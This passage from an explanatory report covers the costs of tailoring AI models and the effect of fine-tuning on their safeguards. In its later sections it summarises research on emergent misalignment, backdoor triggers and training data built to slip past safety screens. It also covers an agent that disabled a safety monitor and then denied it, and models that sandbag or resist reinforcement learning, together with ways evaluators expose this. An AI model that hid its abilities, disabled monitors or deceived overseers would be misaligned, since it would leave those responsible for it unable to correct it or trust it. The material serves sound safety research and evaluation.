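The advice helped every time, even across companies, and the agents fixed about as many faults in fewer steps. The size of the gain depended on what the new model lacked. On Kalamang, the guide added almost 13 points for GPT-4o mini but only 1.6 for GPT-5, which already translated nearly as well as a human expert. The tax gain was larger on the new model than on the old one, but the test had only 25 tax profiles.

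The paper's headline 27.4% improvement on tax is relative and corresponds to 18.4 percentage points. The abstract lists 24.6% fewer steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reduction for Gemini 3 Pro, calculated from its step counts, is 17%.

ExecTune's guides may transfer less well to other closed models, since their training favours strategies that one closed model can follow. Lingam and colleagues kept the closed model fixed for each task, so they didn't test this. A stronger model might follow the same strategies easily, or might do better with its own plan. In the Advisor experiments, frontier models that could choose when to ask the guide for help rarely did.

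A guide has one practical advantage over a fine-tuned closed model, because the customer keeps the guide's weights. If GPT-4.1 mini were shut down, the insurer would still have the guide trained to advise it, and could test the guide's advice on GPT-6 Luna the same day.

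## What does each route cost, and when is an open model the better buy?

A firm that uses a tailored model pays the provider for every request and for any training, at published prices. It also pays staff to prepare the prompt or training data and to keep the system working when the model changes. This labour is harder to estimate than the provider's charges and can easily cost more. Customers also have to wait for answers.

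Suppose the insurer wants a model to answer short customer questions. Its standing prompt of 5,000 tokens holds the house style, the rules and some sample replies. A typical question is 200 tokens long and a typical reply is 300. Except in the last row, the table uses prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest Gemini model that customers can tune. The token-by-token row is hypothetical, because Gemini has no logit bias.

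| Route | Preparation | Price of one reply | Delay | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with caching | Writing and testing the prompt | $0.0033 | One call | Revise and retest for each new model |
| Tuned model | 100 to 500 checked examples, plus about $7.50 for training | $0.0026 | One call with a short prompt | Retrain and retest when the base model retires |
| Best of eight | A prompt and a scorer | $0.033 | The slowest of eight calls, then scoring | Same as a prompt, plus the scorer |
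| Guide model | Thousands of graded requests | Over $0.0033, plus running the guide | The guide first, then the call | Retest the guide with each new model |
| Token-by-token steering | A tuned small model | $0.16, plus running the small models | 300 calls in a row | Retrain if the tokenizer changes |
| Tuned open-weight model | The same examples, plus under $7 for training | Rent for a machine, busy or idle | Depends on the machine | The firm runs it and decides when to replace it |

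### Caching against tuning

From 1 January 2027, Gemini 3.8 Flash will cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Cached input will cost $0.15 per million tokens. Until then, Google is giving customers credits worth half of what they spend on the model. A tuning project that starts in December will run mostly at the full price, so the calculations here use the full price.

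For a million replies, multiplying the tokens in one request by the price per million tokens gives the bill in dollars:

- Prompt without caching: 5,200 × 1.50 + 300 × 7.50 = $10,050
- Prompt with caching: 5,000 × 0.15 + 200 × 1.50 + 300 × 7.50 = $3,300
- Tuned model with no standing prompt: 200 × 1.50 + 300 × 7.50 = $2,550

Google Cloud lists shorter prompts, which cost less, among the benefits of tuning. In this example, dropping the standing prompt saves the insurer $7,500, but caching alone saves $6,750, or 90% as much, without any training.

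The rest of the saving from tuning depends on where Google runs the model. The figures above are for the global endpoint. An insurer that has to keep its customers' data in the EU would need a regional endpoint, which costs 10% more. Google also charges 1.5 times the base price for tuned models on regional endpoints, so tuning would add to the insurer's costs instead of reducing them.

| Endpoint | Prompt, no caching | Prompt, cached | Tuned |
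|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $10,050 | $3,300 | $2,550 |
| US or EU | $11,055 | $3,630 | $4,208 |

The surcharge may not apply to Gemini 3.8 Flash, because Google's pricing notes conflict. One applies the surcharge to tuned models generally. Another limits it to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, but this note may be out of date, since Google opened 3.8 Flash to tuning only on 20 November. If the second note is correct, the tuned model costs $2,805 on a regional endpoint and is cheaper than caching there too. The rule has also changed since August, when Google Cloud charged 1.5 times the base price for all tuned Gemini 3 models, including on the global endpoint.

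The comparison also depends on the length of the answers. Let $S$ be the number of tokens in the standing prompt, $q$ in the question and $a$ in the answer, and let $m$ be the multiple of the base price that Google charges for a tuned model. Cached input costs a tenth as much as ordinary input, and output costs five times as much, so tuning is cheaper per request when

$$0.1\,S > (m-1)(q+5a)$$

When $m$ is 1.5 and the insurer's question and reply are their usual length, the right-hand side is 850, so tuning is cheaper only if it replaces a prompt of more than 8,500 tokens. If the model only sorts a 200-token letter and returns a 10-token label, the threshold falls to 1,250 tokens. On an EU endpoint, the insurer would save money by tuning a model to sort letters and prompting one to write replies.

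All of this assumes that the prompt is already in the cache for every request. On a regional endpoint with the surcharge, caching is cheaper than tuning only if at least 92% of requests use the cached prompt. The insurer can pay to keep the prompt stored, at $1 per million tokens per hour, or half a cent an hour for 5,000 tokens. Each request that uses the stored prompt saves about two-thirds of a cent, so storage saves more than it costs if at least one arrives every hour.

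### Caching rules can make a shorter prompt more expensive

According to Anthropic, writing a prompt to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts five minutes and twice the input price if it lasts an hour. Reading it back usually costs a tenth of the input price, but a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. At the usual rate, the five-minute cache saves money by the second request and the one-hour cache by the third. OpenAI uses the same multiples of 1.25 and a tenth in its batch prices for GPT-6 Astra.

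Google charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached input on its Gemini 4 models. From 12 January 2027, it will charge 1.25 times the input price for cache writes on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and later models.

Google Cloud caches a shared opening on Gemini 4 only if it has at least 4,096 tokens. If the insurer trims its standing prompt from 5,000 tokens to 4,000, the prompt becomes too short to cache. On Gemini 4 Hydrogen, it would then cost $0.006 per request, sixteen times the $0.000375 for the longer, cached version. The minimum for Claude Opus 5 is only 512 tokens, so most working prompts qualify.

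### Reasoning and the choice of model

Providers bill hidden reasoning as output. If Gemini 3.8 Flash writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, that adds $7,500 per million replies, more than twice the whole bill for the cached prompt. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* warns that the model may use more tokens, especially at higher effort levels, and suggests lower levels for customers who need to save computing resources. Supervised training teaches a model to answer directly, so the insurer should test whether its tuned model does as well at a lower effort level. Lowering the level could save more than removing the standing prompt.

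Tuning can also save money by making a cheaper model good enough. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models, has cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens since a promotion ended on 30 November. A million of the insurer's replies would cost $7,800 on Argon with a cached prompt. A tuned 3.8 Flash that wrote equally good replies would cost $5,250 less on the global endpoint.

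The insurer should try Gemini 4 Hydrogen first, though. It has the same input and output prices as 3.8 Flash, but its cached input costs half as much, which brings the bill to $2,925 before any charge for cache writes. A tuned 3.8 Flash would save just $375 per million replies compared with prompting this newer model.

OpenAI's prices make the older tuned models even harder to justify. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists tuned GPT-4.1 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, so a million replies without a standing prompt would cost $4,200. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80% in July, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. With the full 5,000-token prompt and no caching, Luna would cost $1,400 for the same replies, plus any reasoning. Axios links the price pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic partly to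 cheaper Chinese open-weight models. A firm that trains a model to save money could lose that saving at the next price cut.

### What it costs to prepare

Training a Gemini model costs little. Google charges $10 per million training tokens for 3.8 Flash and counts each example again on every pass through the data. With 500 examples of 500 tokens each and three passes, the insurer would pay for 750,000 tokens, or $7.50. On the global endpoint, it would recover that after 10,000 requests if the tuned model replaced a cached prompt, or after 1,000 if it replaced an uncached one.

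The examples cost far more. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 of them. Checking 500 old replies at five minutes each would take a member of staff about 42 hours, which comes to roughly $1,670 at an assumed labour cost of $40 an hour. The insurer would need more than 2.2 million replies to recover that through the saving over a cached prompt. A small firm that tunes a model mainly to shorten the prompt may never break even, so it would need to gain accuracy or consistency as well.

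Google Cloud advises matching training examples to the format and context of real use, so an insurer that plans to drop its standing prompt should leave it out of the training file. Including the prompt in every example would raise the training bill from $7.50 to $82.50 and train the model to work with a prompt it won't receive.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs fewer examples, but its cost is harder to predict because Google Cloud bills for the tokens generated during training, and their number depends partly on the length of the model's outputs. Someone also has to build and test the reward function.

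Writing a prompt takes work too, but the insurer would probably have to do it anyway. Google Cloud tells customers to find the best prompt first and to fine-tune only if they still need better results. An optimiser adds little to the bill. GEPA's runs on GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, cost $86 in total for six tasks. Training a guide model costs much more because every piece of advice needs its own graded answer from the closed model.

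### Extra calls and waiting time

Drawing eight replies with a cached prompt costs $0.0264. Having the same model score all eight adds $0.0066, if it reads 500 tokens of question and reply and writes a 10-token verdict for each. The total of $0.033 is ten times the price of one reply, excluding any instructions for the scorer. The delay grows much less than the cost because the insurer can request all eight replies at once.

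Steering token by token costs far more because each of the reply's 300 tokens needs its own request. Even with no standing prompt, those requests contain 104,850 input tokens in total. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices, the reply would cost about $0.16, roughly 60 times as much as one from a tuned model. At half a second per request, it would take two and a half minutes.

For work that can wait, Google's Deferred tier halves the price of requests and aims to finish them within 24 hours. At half price, a cached prompt would cost the insurer $1,650 per million replies, well below the tuned model's standard price. Google lists 3.8 Flash as supported in this tier but doesn't mention tuned versions, so the insurer should check whether the discount also applies to its tuned model before counting on it.

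### Moving to the next model

A tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. If the insurer has kept its examples, retraining costs another few dollars, but the insurer also has to test the new model and update its software. There may also be no suitable successor. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer described running a production service on tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down on 17 June 2026. At the time, no Gemini 3 model supported supervised fine-tuning.

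Google still listed a training price for 2.5 Pro in late November, so it may have postponed the shutdown. But the Gemini 3 models on the same list are all Flash or Flash-Lite, so the customer would have to move to a smaller class of model to keep tuning. Retraining at the last minute is also risky. In December 2025, Google Cloud excluded supervised fine-tuning from its service-level commitments, and by default it guaranteed each project capacity for only one tuning job at a time.

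Prompts don't expire in the same way, but instructions that helped an old model can make a new one worse. Developers used to tell Claude to check its work before answering. Claude Opus 5 does this without being asked, and Anthropic advises deleting those instructions because they make the model check too much. Opus 5 also writes longer answers than Opus 4.8 by default. Lowering the effort level doesn't reliably shorten them, so developers have to rewrite their instructions about length. Anthropic also recommends retesting effort levels instead of keeping the old setting.

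Changing only the model name from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 can raise a developer's bill, even though both models cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus 5 reasons by default, while Opus 4.8 did so only on request. A 300-token reply costs $0.0075 in output, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning would add $0.025, more than quadrupling the output charge. Developers can turn off reasoning in Opus 5 at all but the two highest effort levels.

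A prompt that helps one model may not help another, as the experiments with GEPA's prompts showed. OpenAI recommends sending representative requests to both the old and new models and comparing the output, delay and cost before switching.

The insurer should keep its prompts and test letters in its own files, because providers also retire the tools around their models. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its service for storing reusable prompts and for its evaluation tools. It told customers to move their prompts into their own code and their tests to another product, Promptfoo.

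### Tuning an open-weight model

If the insurer trains an open-weight model, it can keep the trained weights. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists 24 models that customers can train, including versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. The service puts the finished weights in the customer's storage, and the customer can run them on Google's cloud or elsewhere. The insurer can then use the same model for as long as it wants.

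Training costs are also low. The insurer's 750,000 training tokens would cost about $0.50 with Llama 3.1 8B and $5.12 with Gemma 3 27B. Most of the models accept training examples of up to 8,192 tokens, which is enough for letters but may not be enough for a full claims file. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted examples of up to 131,072 tokens.

Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives developers more control by letting them write the training procedure, including the loss function, which the company then runs on its own machines. Tinker trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models and lets developers download the adapters. It suits teams that want to design their own training method without managing a cluster of processors.

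Running the model is usually the larger expense. A tuned open model on Google's cloud needs a dedicated machine, which the customer pays for even when it is idle. Suppose a suitable machine costs $1 an hour, or $720 for a 30-day month. At $0.00255 per reply, tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost as much as the machine at about 282,000 replies a month, or six to seven a minute around the clock. Below that volume, Gemini is cheaper. Adding a backup machine would double the break-even point, and neither figure includes the cost of staff to keep the machines running.

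The insurer could also prompt an open model that Google already hosts, such as Gemma 4 26B, which costs $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.60 per million output tokens and $0.015 per million cached input tokens. With the full standing prompt, a million replies would cost $960 without caching and $285 with it. The $720 machine would be cheaper than the cached option only if it handled more than 2.5 million replies a month, which is probably more than one inexpensive machine could do. On price alone, the insurer should try prompting a hosted open model before it trains and runs one. Training makes sense if the prompted model isn't accurate enough, or if the insurer needs to control the weights.

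### Where small tuned models win

*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared small tuned models of BERT's generation with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus. The tasks included identifying sentiment, emotions and political positions in news, tweets and speeches. The tuned models outperformed the large ones in every case. However, the large models received instructions but no examples, and all of them are now well out of date.

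Newer work still favours small models on narrow tasks with plenty of examples. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, small models rivalled frontier models at extracting relationships from text, although the frontier models again had no examples. Bornschein and colleagues gave examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a tuned Gemma 2 model still easily beat it at keeping a running count of binary digits.

Training a model for a specific task helps less when the task draws on broad ability. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, the open model Qwen2.5 7B was trained directly and translated Kalamang better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did without a guide, but worse than GPT-5. Similarly, the general model o1-preview overtook the specially tuned Med-Gemini on medical exams.

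The insurer's best use for a small tuned model is sorting letters. The categories rarely change, staff have already labelled thousands of examples, and a program can compare the output with the correct label. Complaints that involve several policies or an unfamiliar legal point are better suited to a strong closed model. The insurer could use both by having the small model send letters it sorts with low confidence to the closed one. This is easy with an open model because the insurer can read all its token probabilities.

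### Training on another model's answers

A firm without enough examples could have a strong model write them. Google Cloud offers this as distillation: a large "teacher" model answers the customer's prompts, and the service trains a smaller "student" on the answers. Google recommends the method for step-by-step reasoning in areas such as mathematics and medicine, where the teacher is much better than the student. The gains are smaller for short factual lookups and for tasks the student already does well. The customer pays for both the teacher's answers and the training.

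The only teacher on Google's list is GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, and the students are Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. Using a closed model as the teacher may breach the provider's terms. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products. The terms made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer didn't distribute or sell them. Anthropic and Google also restricted the use of their services to build competing models.

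Under those terms, the insurer could have used GPT to label old letters and trained a private sorting model on the labels. Training a model to write replies would have been less clearly allowed, because OpenAI also sells models that do that job. The terms may have changed, so the insurer should read the current version before generating training data. It can avoid the question by training on replies its staff drafted without a closed model.

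## Does tailoring a model weaken its safeguards?

Some of a closed model's safeguards are in its weights, because the maker has trained it to refuse certain requests and to prioritize some instructions over others. The rest, such as filters and monitoring, are in the software around the model. Prompting changes neither the weights nor the software. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can alter the trained refusals. Decoding-time control leaves those refusals in place but can replace what the model would have written.

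### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including which instructions they should follow when two conflict. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The levels below come from the earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), with examples for a chatbot that the insurer might run.

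| Level | Source of the instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Spec and its detailed policies | Never help to build a weapon of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or its own messages | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The firm that builds on the API | Give no legal advice |
| User | The person using the chatbot | Reply in French |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that context can change | The usual tone of an answer |
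| No authority | Quoted text, tool output, the model's own earlier messages | "Approve this claim", in a letter the customer pasted in |

The names are easy to misread because a system prompt the insurer writes counts as a developer instruction. System-level instructions come from OpenAI, which may add messages the developer never sees.

The model should ignore an instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or with a later one at the same level. If an insurer's prompt rules out legal advice and a customer asks whether to sue, the model should follow the insurer's rule. The customer can still get a reply in French if the insurer hasn't said anything about language.

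Many of the Spec's rules are defaults. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model may infer from context that the user wants a different tone, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when explicitly instructed. The October version moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, a change Mowshowitz regretted. Users can explicitly override rules at that level, so an insurer whose agent can edit claim records should put its own limits in the prompt, where they take precedence over the user's instructions.

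OpenAI trains its models to follow this order, but no software enforces it the way masking enforces a JSON schema, and OpenAI admits that the models don't yet follow it fully. Training may lag behind the document, miss unusual cases, or teach something that carries over to new situations in unintended ways. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) gives an example from the week before the update, when OpenAI reported that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and later denied it.

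### What ordinary training does to refusals

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss only by making the supplied answers more likely. If the insurer's file contains 500 helpful replies and no refusals, the loss doesn't penalize the model for answering requests it used to refuse.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Llama 2 on widely used sets of harmless instructions. Both models then complied with more harmful requests than before.

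Later work also suggests that tailoring a model can weaken its safeguards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which harmless training raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every token. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps on human-written data, though its answers had also become slightly incoherent. The insurer's old letters are also human-written, so the insurer should test refusals after training even if every letter is correct.

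### The insecure-code experiment

Fine-tuning can lead a model to give hostile answers, which is a separate effect from making it refuse less often. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes answered that it wanted to harm or control people.

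On eight questions, 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, 6% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned.

The effect didn't appear in comparison models trained on secure code, or in those trained on insecure code where the user gave a harmless reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also notes both results. Flawed code alone therefore can't be the cause. The implied intent seems to matter, because hiding a flaw from a user who trusts the assistant is deceptive, unlike supplying one on request.

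Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with one trained to accept harmful requests. The second model accepted such requests far more often but showed much less malicious behavior in general. A safety test that only counts refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than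 obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when the grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a score carries much less information than a written example.

A firm is unlikely to train a model only on wrong answers, so Wang and colleagues also tested mixes of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or when 75% of the code was. They warn that smaller shares could still do harm. If some of the insurer's old letters wrongly told customers they had no claim, checking the letters before training would protect the model's general behaviour as well as its accuracy.

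### Why a narrow task has broad effects

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. A model's original training text contains many kinds of character, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the internal features associated with such characters, because this makes the bad answers more likely and so lowers the loss. The same features also affect answers on other subjects. The researchers identified one feature, which they called the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed the problem.

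In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern.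 Rewriting the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

These findings are partly compatible. Strengthening a feature can cause misalignment, but that doesn't prove that every fine-tuning run works through that feature or affects all subjects equally. Li and colleagues also found that the internal direction linked to misalignment after training on insecure code was almost unrelated to the one found after training on bad medical advice. Removing the code direction from a model trained on the medical data made that model worse. A provider therefore can't count on one internal detector to catch every case. This gives the insurer a reason to test its tuned model on the subjects its letters cover, such as health, debt and legal disputes, as well as on a standard set of questions.

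### How often it happens and how to reduce it

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o. They also tested 12 open-weight models, and the result appeared in both training runs for only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, and in one run for three others. To rule out damage from fine-tuning in general, they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code did.

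Being small does not generally protect a model, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them scored significantly worse on the same alignment test. Some of this decline is unsurprising, because the test includes questions about harm and safety and the training data taught the models to give harmful advice.

Stopping training early often helps prevent misalignment. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, a version saved partway through had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. One run with DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% after 8 of 40 steps. With the medical data, no saved version both kept 90% of the task and avoided misalignment. Google's tuning service now offers checkpoints from partway through training, so its customers could try this. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't have such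 checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they trained it at 3% of the default learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. This makes the model less likely to treat that behaviour as normal, much as with the request for a security class. In a 2025 experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein describe, the technique cut misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%, but suitable prompts could bring much of it back.

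More training can also repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues reduced their insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such quick repairs. A few good examples seemed to realign its models almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

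### What providers check

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data with its moderation service and a system based on GPT-4. A year later, it said it ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and monitored their use. Microsoft has also checked data before training and tested the finished model before deployment.

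Screening works best on text that is openly harmful. It can miss code with a hidden flaw, or plausible but wrong advice about brakes, because neither contains threats or abuse for a filter to find. Wang and colleagues warned in 2025 that such data might get past the safeguards on a fine-tuning service. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model, and with enough attempts it succeeded. A clean screening report therefore can't show that a tuned model is safe, though the result doesn't measure the risk for an ordinary customer, since the target was small and the test deliberately adversarial.

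Testing the finished model covers part of this gap, but only for behaviour that the test brings out. Betley and colleagues trained a model that became misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a test without the trigger would have missed the misalignment. Measuring a model's internal activations can sometimes give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic-persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their ordinary test still found no misalignment. Customers can't run this check on a closed model because they can't access its activations.

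*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate can hide large changes in particular behaviours and can make a loss of ability look like a change in values. It proposes measuring eight behaviours separately and comparing each result with those from the base model and from models trained on harmless data. An insurer could apply the same idea on a small scale by testing privacy, false promises and dangerous advice separately, before and after training.

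The bluntest precaution is to limit who can fine-tune which models. People can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards on purpose, so a provider has to plan for malicious customers as well as careless ones. But these limits also shut out researchers who fine-tune models to test them.

### When training is the safer choice

Leaving a model's weights unchanged doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. The model may stop following its system prompt in a long conversation, or a persistent customer may get it to break a rule. Even examples in a prompt can cause some misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a 2025 experiment in which harmful medical or security examples in the prompt led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code had no such effect. A firm can remove the cause by deleting those examples from the prompt, but if it has trained a model on them, it needs to go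 back to an earlier model or train again.

Fine-tuning can also teach safer behaviour. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, and made models substantially safer with little loss of ability. Too many examples made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. The insurer could add letters to its training data in which staff declined to give legal advice or passed a distressed customer to a colleague, along with normal replies to similar requests. These examples might work better than a rule in the prompt for a chatbot that handles only insurance questions. The insurer should keep the rule as well, because the two can fail in different conversations.

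### Safeguards at the decoding stage

The evidence on decoding-time control is thinner. Liu and colleagues' steered Llama 2 produced no toxic output in their test, and its written answers were more truthful than those of the directly tuned model. But they started from a base model without an assistant's safety training, so their results show that steering can add safeguards but provide little evidence on whether it preserves those already in a finished closed model. Proxy-tuning also passes on what the small model has learned, so if fine-tuning misaligned that model, its harmful preferences could affect the large model's output.

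Format controls carry the more ordinary risk of leaving out an answer the model needs. A schema that allows only "approve" or "reject" keeps the model from sending a doubtful claim to a person, much like the letter schema that had no "unclear" category. A separate program that checks finished letters for promises of payment would add protection without changing the model, but it would catch only the problems its developers anticipated.

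### When the law treats the customer as a provider

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. A firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The firm's duties then generally cover only the modification.

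A customer often can't find out how much computation a closed model's training took. In that case, the guidelines instead use a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

The insurer's training job is nowhere near either figure. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. Suppose the closed model has a trillion weights and the insurer trains it on 750,000 tokens:

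$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 750{,}000 = 4.5 \times 10^{18}$$

That is about 740,000 times less than a third of $10^{25}$. Prompting, logit biases and schemas don't count towards the threshold because they involve no training. The insurer still has to meet any rules that apply to the system it builds, such as telling customers that they are talking to an AI.

The threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples would also fall far below it.

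## What do outside evaluators lose without fine-tuning?

AI companies and governments use outside evaluators to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A test shows what the model did with the evaluator's prompts and tools, but anyone deciding whether to release the model needs to know what it could do. Elicitation is the work of closing this gap, and fine-tuning is one way to do it. No provider has announced open sign-up for tuning its best model, so outside evaluators need a private arrangement with the provider to fine-tune it.

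A model that answers 30 of 100 virology questions correctly may know no more than that, or it may have received a poor prompt, refused some questions, or deliberately given wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so a test based on prompts shows only the least that a model can do.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary supplies part of the skill itself. An evaluator can prove that a skill exists by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator train the model to attempt the task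 properly instead of searching for a prompt.

### Experiments with password-locked models

To compare elicitation methods, researchers need a model whose full ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate Pythia-1B when the password was absent. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

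In programming and competition maths, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the model can learn more from a full written solution than from a one-letter answer. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

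Poor demonstrations, taken from the weaker Llama 7B, worked less well. The model often stayed far below its password score, no matter how many of them the researchers used. This makes the strongest models harder to test, because evaluators may have no better model to provide demonstrations. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their own finding weakens the conclusions of such tests.

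If nobody can write good answers but a program can check them, the evaluator can try reinforcement fine-tuning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64, repeating this 50 times. The method recovered most of the programming skill but did much worse on maths. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that there was rarely a correct solution to reward.

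A model can also cause this failure. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to avoid high-scoring actions on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the skills, although the models still did well on related tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless worked examples restored them quickly. An evaluator who could use only a reinforcement service might therefore miss a skill that supervised training would reveal.

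### Steering as an alternative to training

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden skills. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover coding skills. Steering failed, and the paper recommended fine-tuning.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that a different kind of steering does work. The usual kind adds a fixed amount to the activations. Le and colleagues instead replace one component of them:

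$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and $v$ is the direction from the model's average activations when it sandbags to its average when it answers honestly. The formula replaces the model's current position along $v$ with $t^{*}$, the honest position. In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when it sandbagged and 68 when it answered honestly. Accuracy stayed low until the position moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. An edit that moved it only to 0 left most of the skill hidden.

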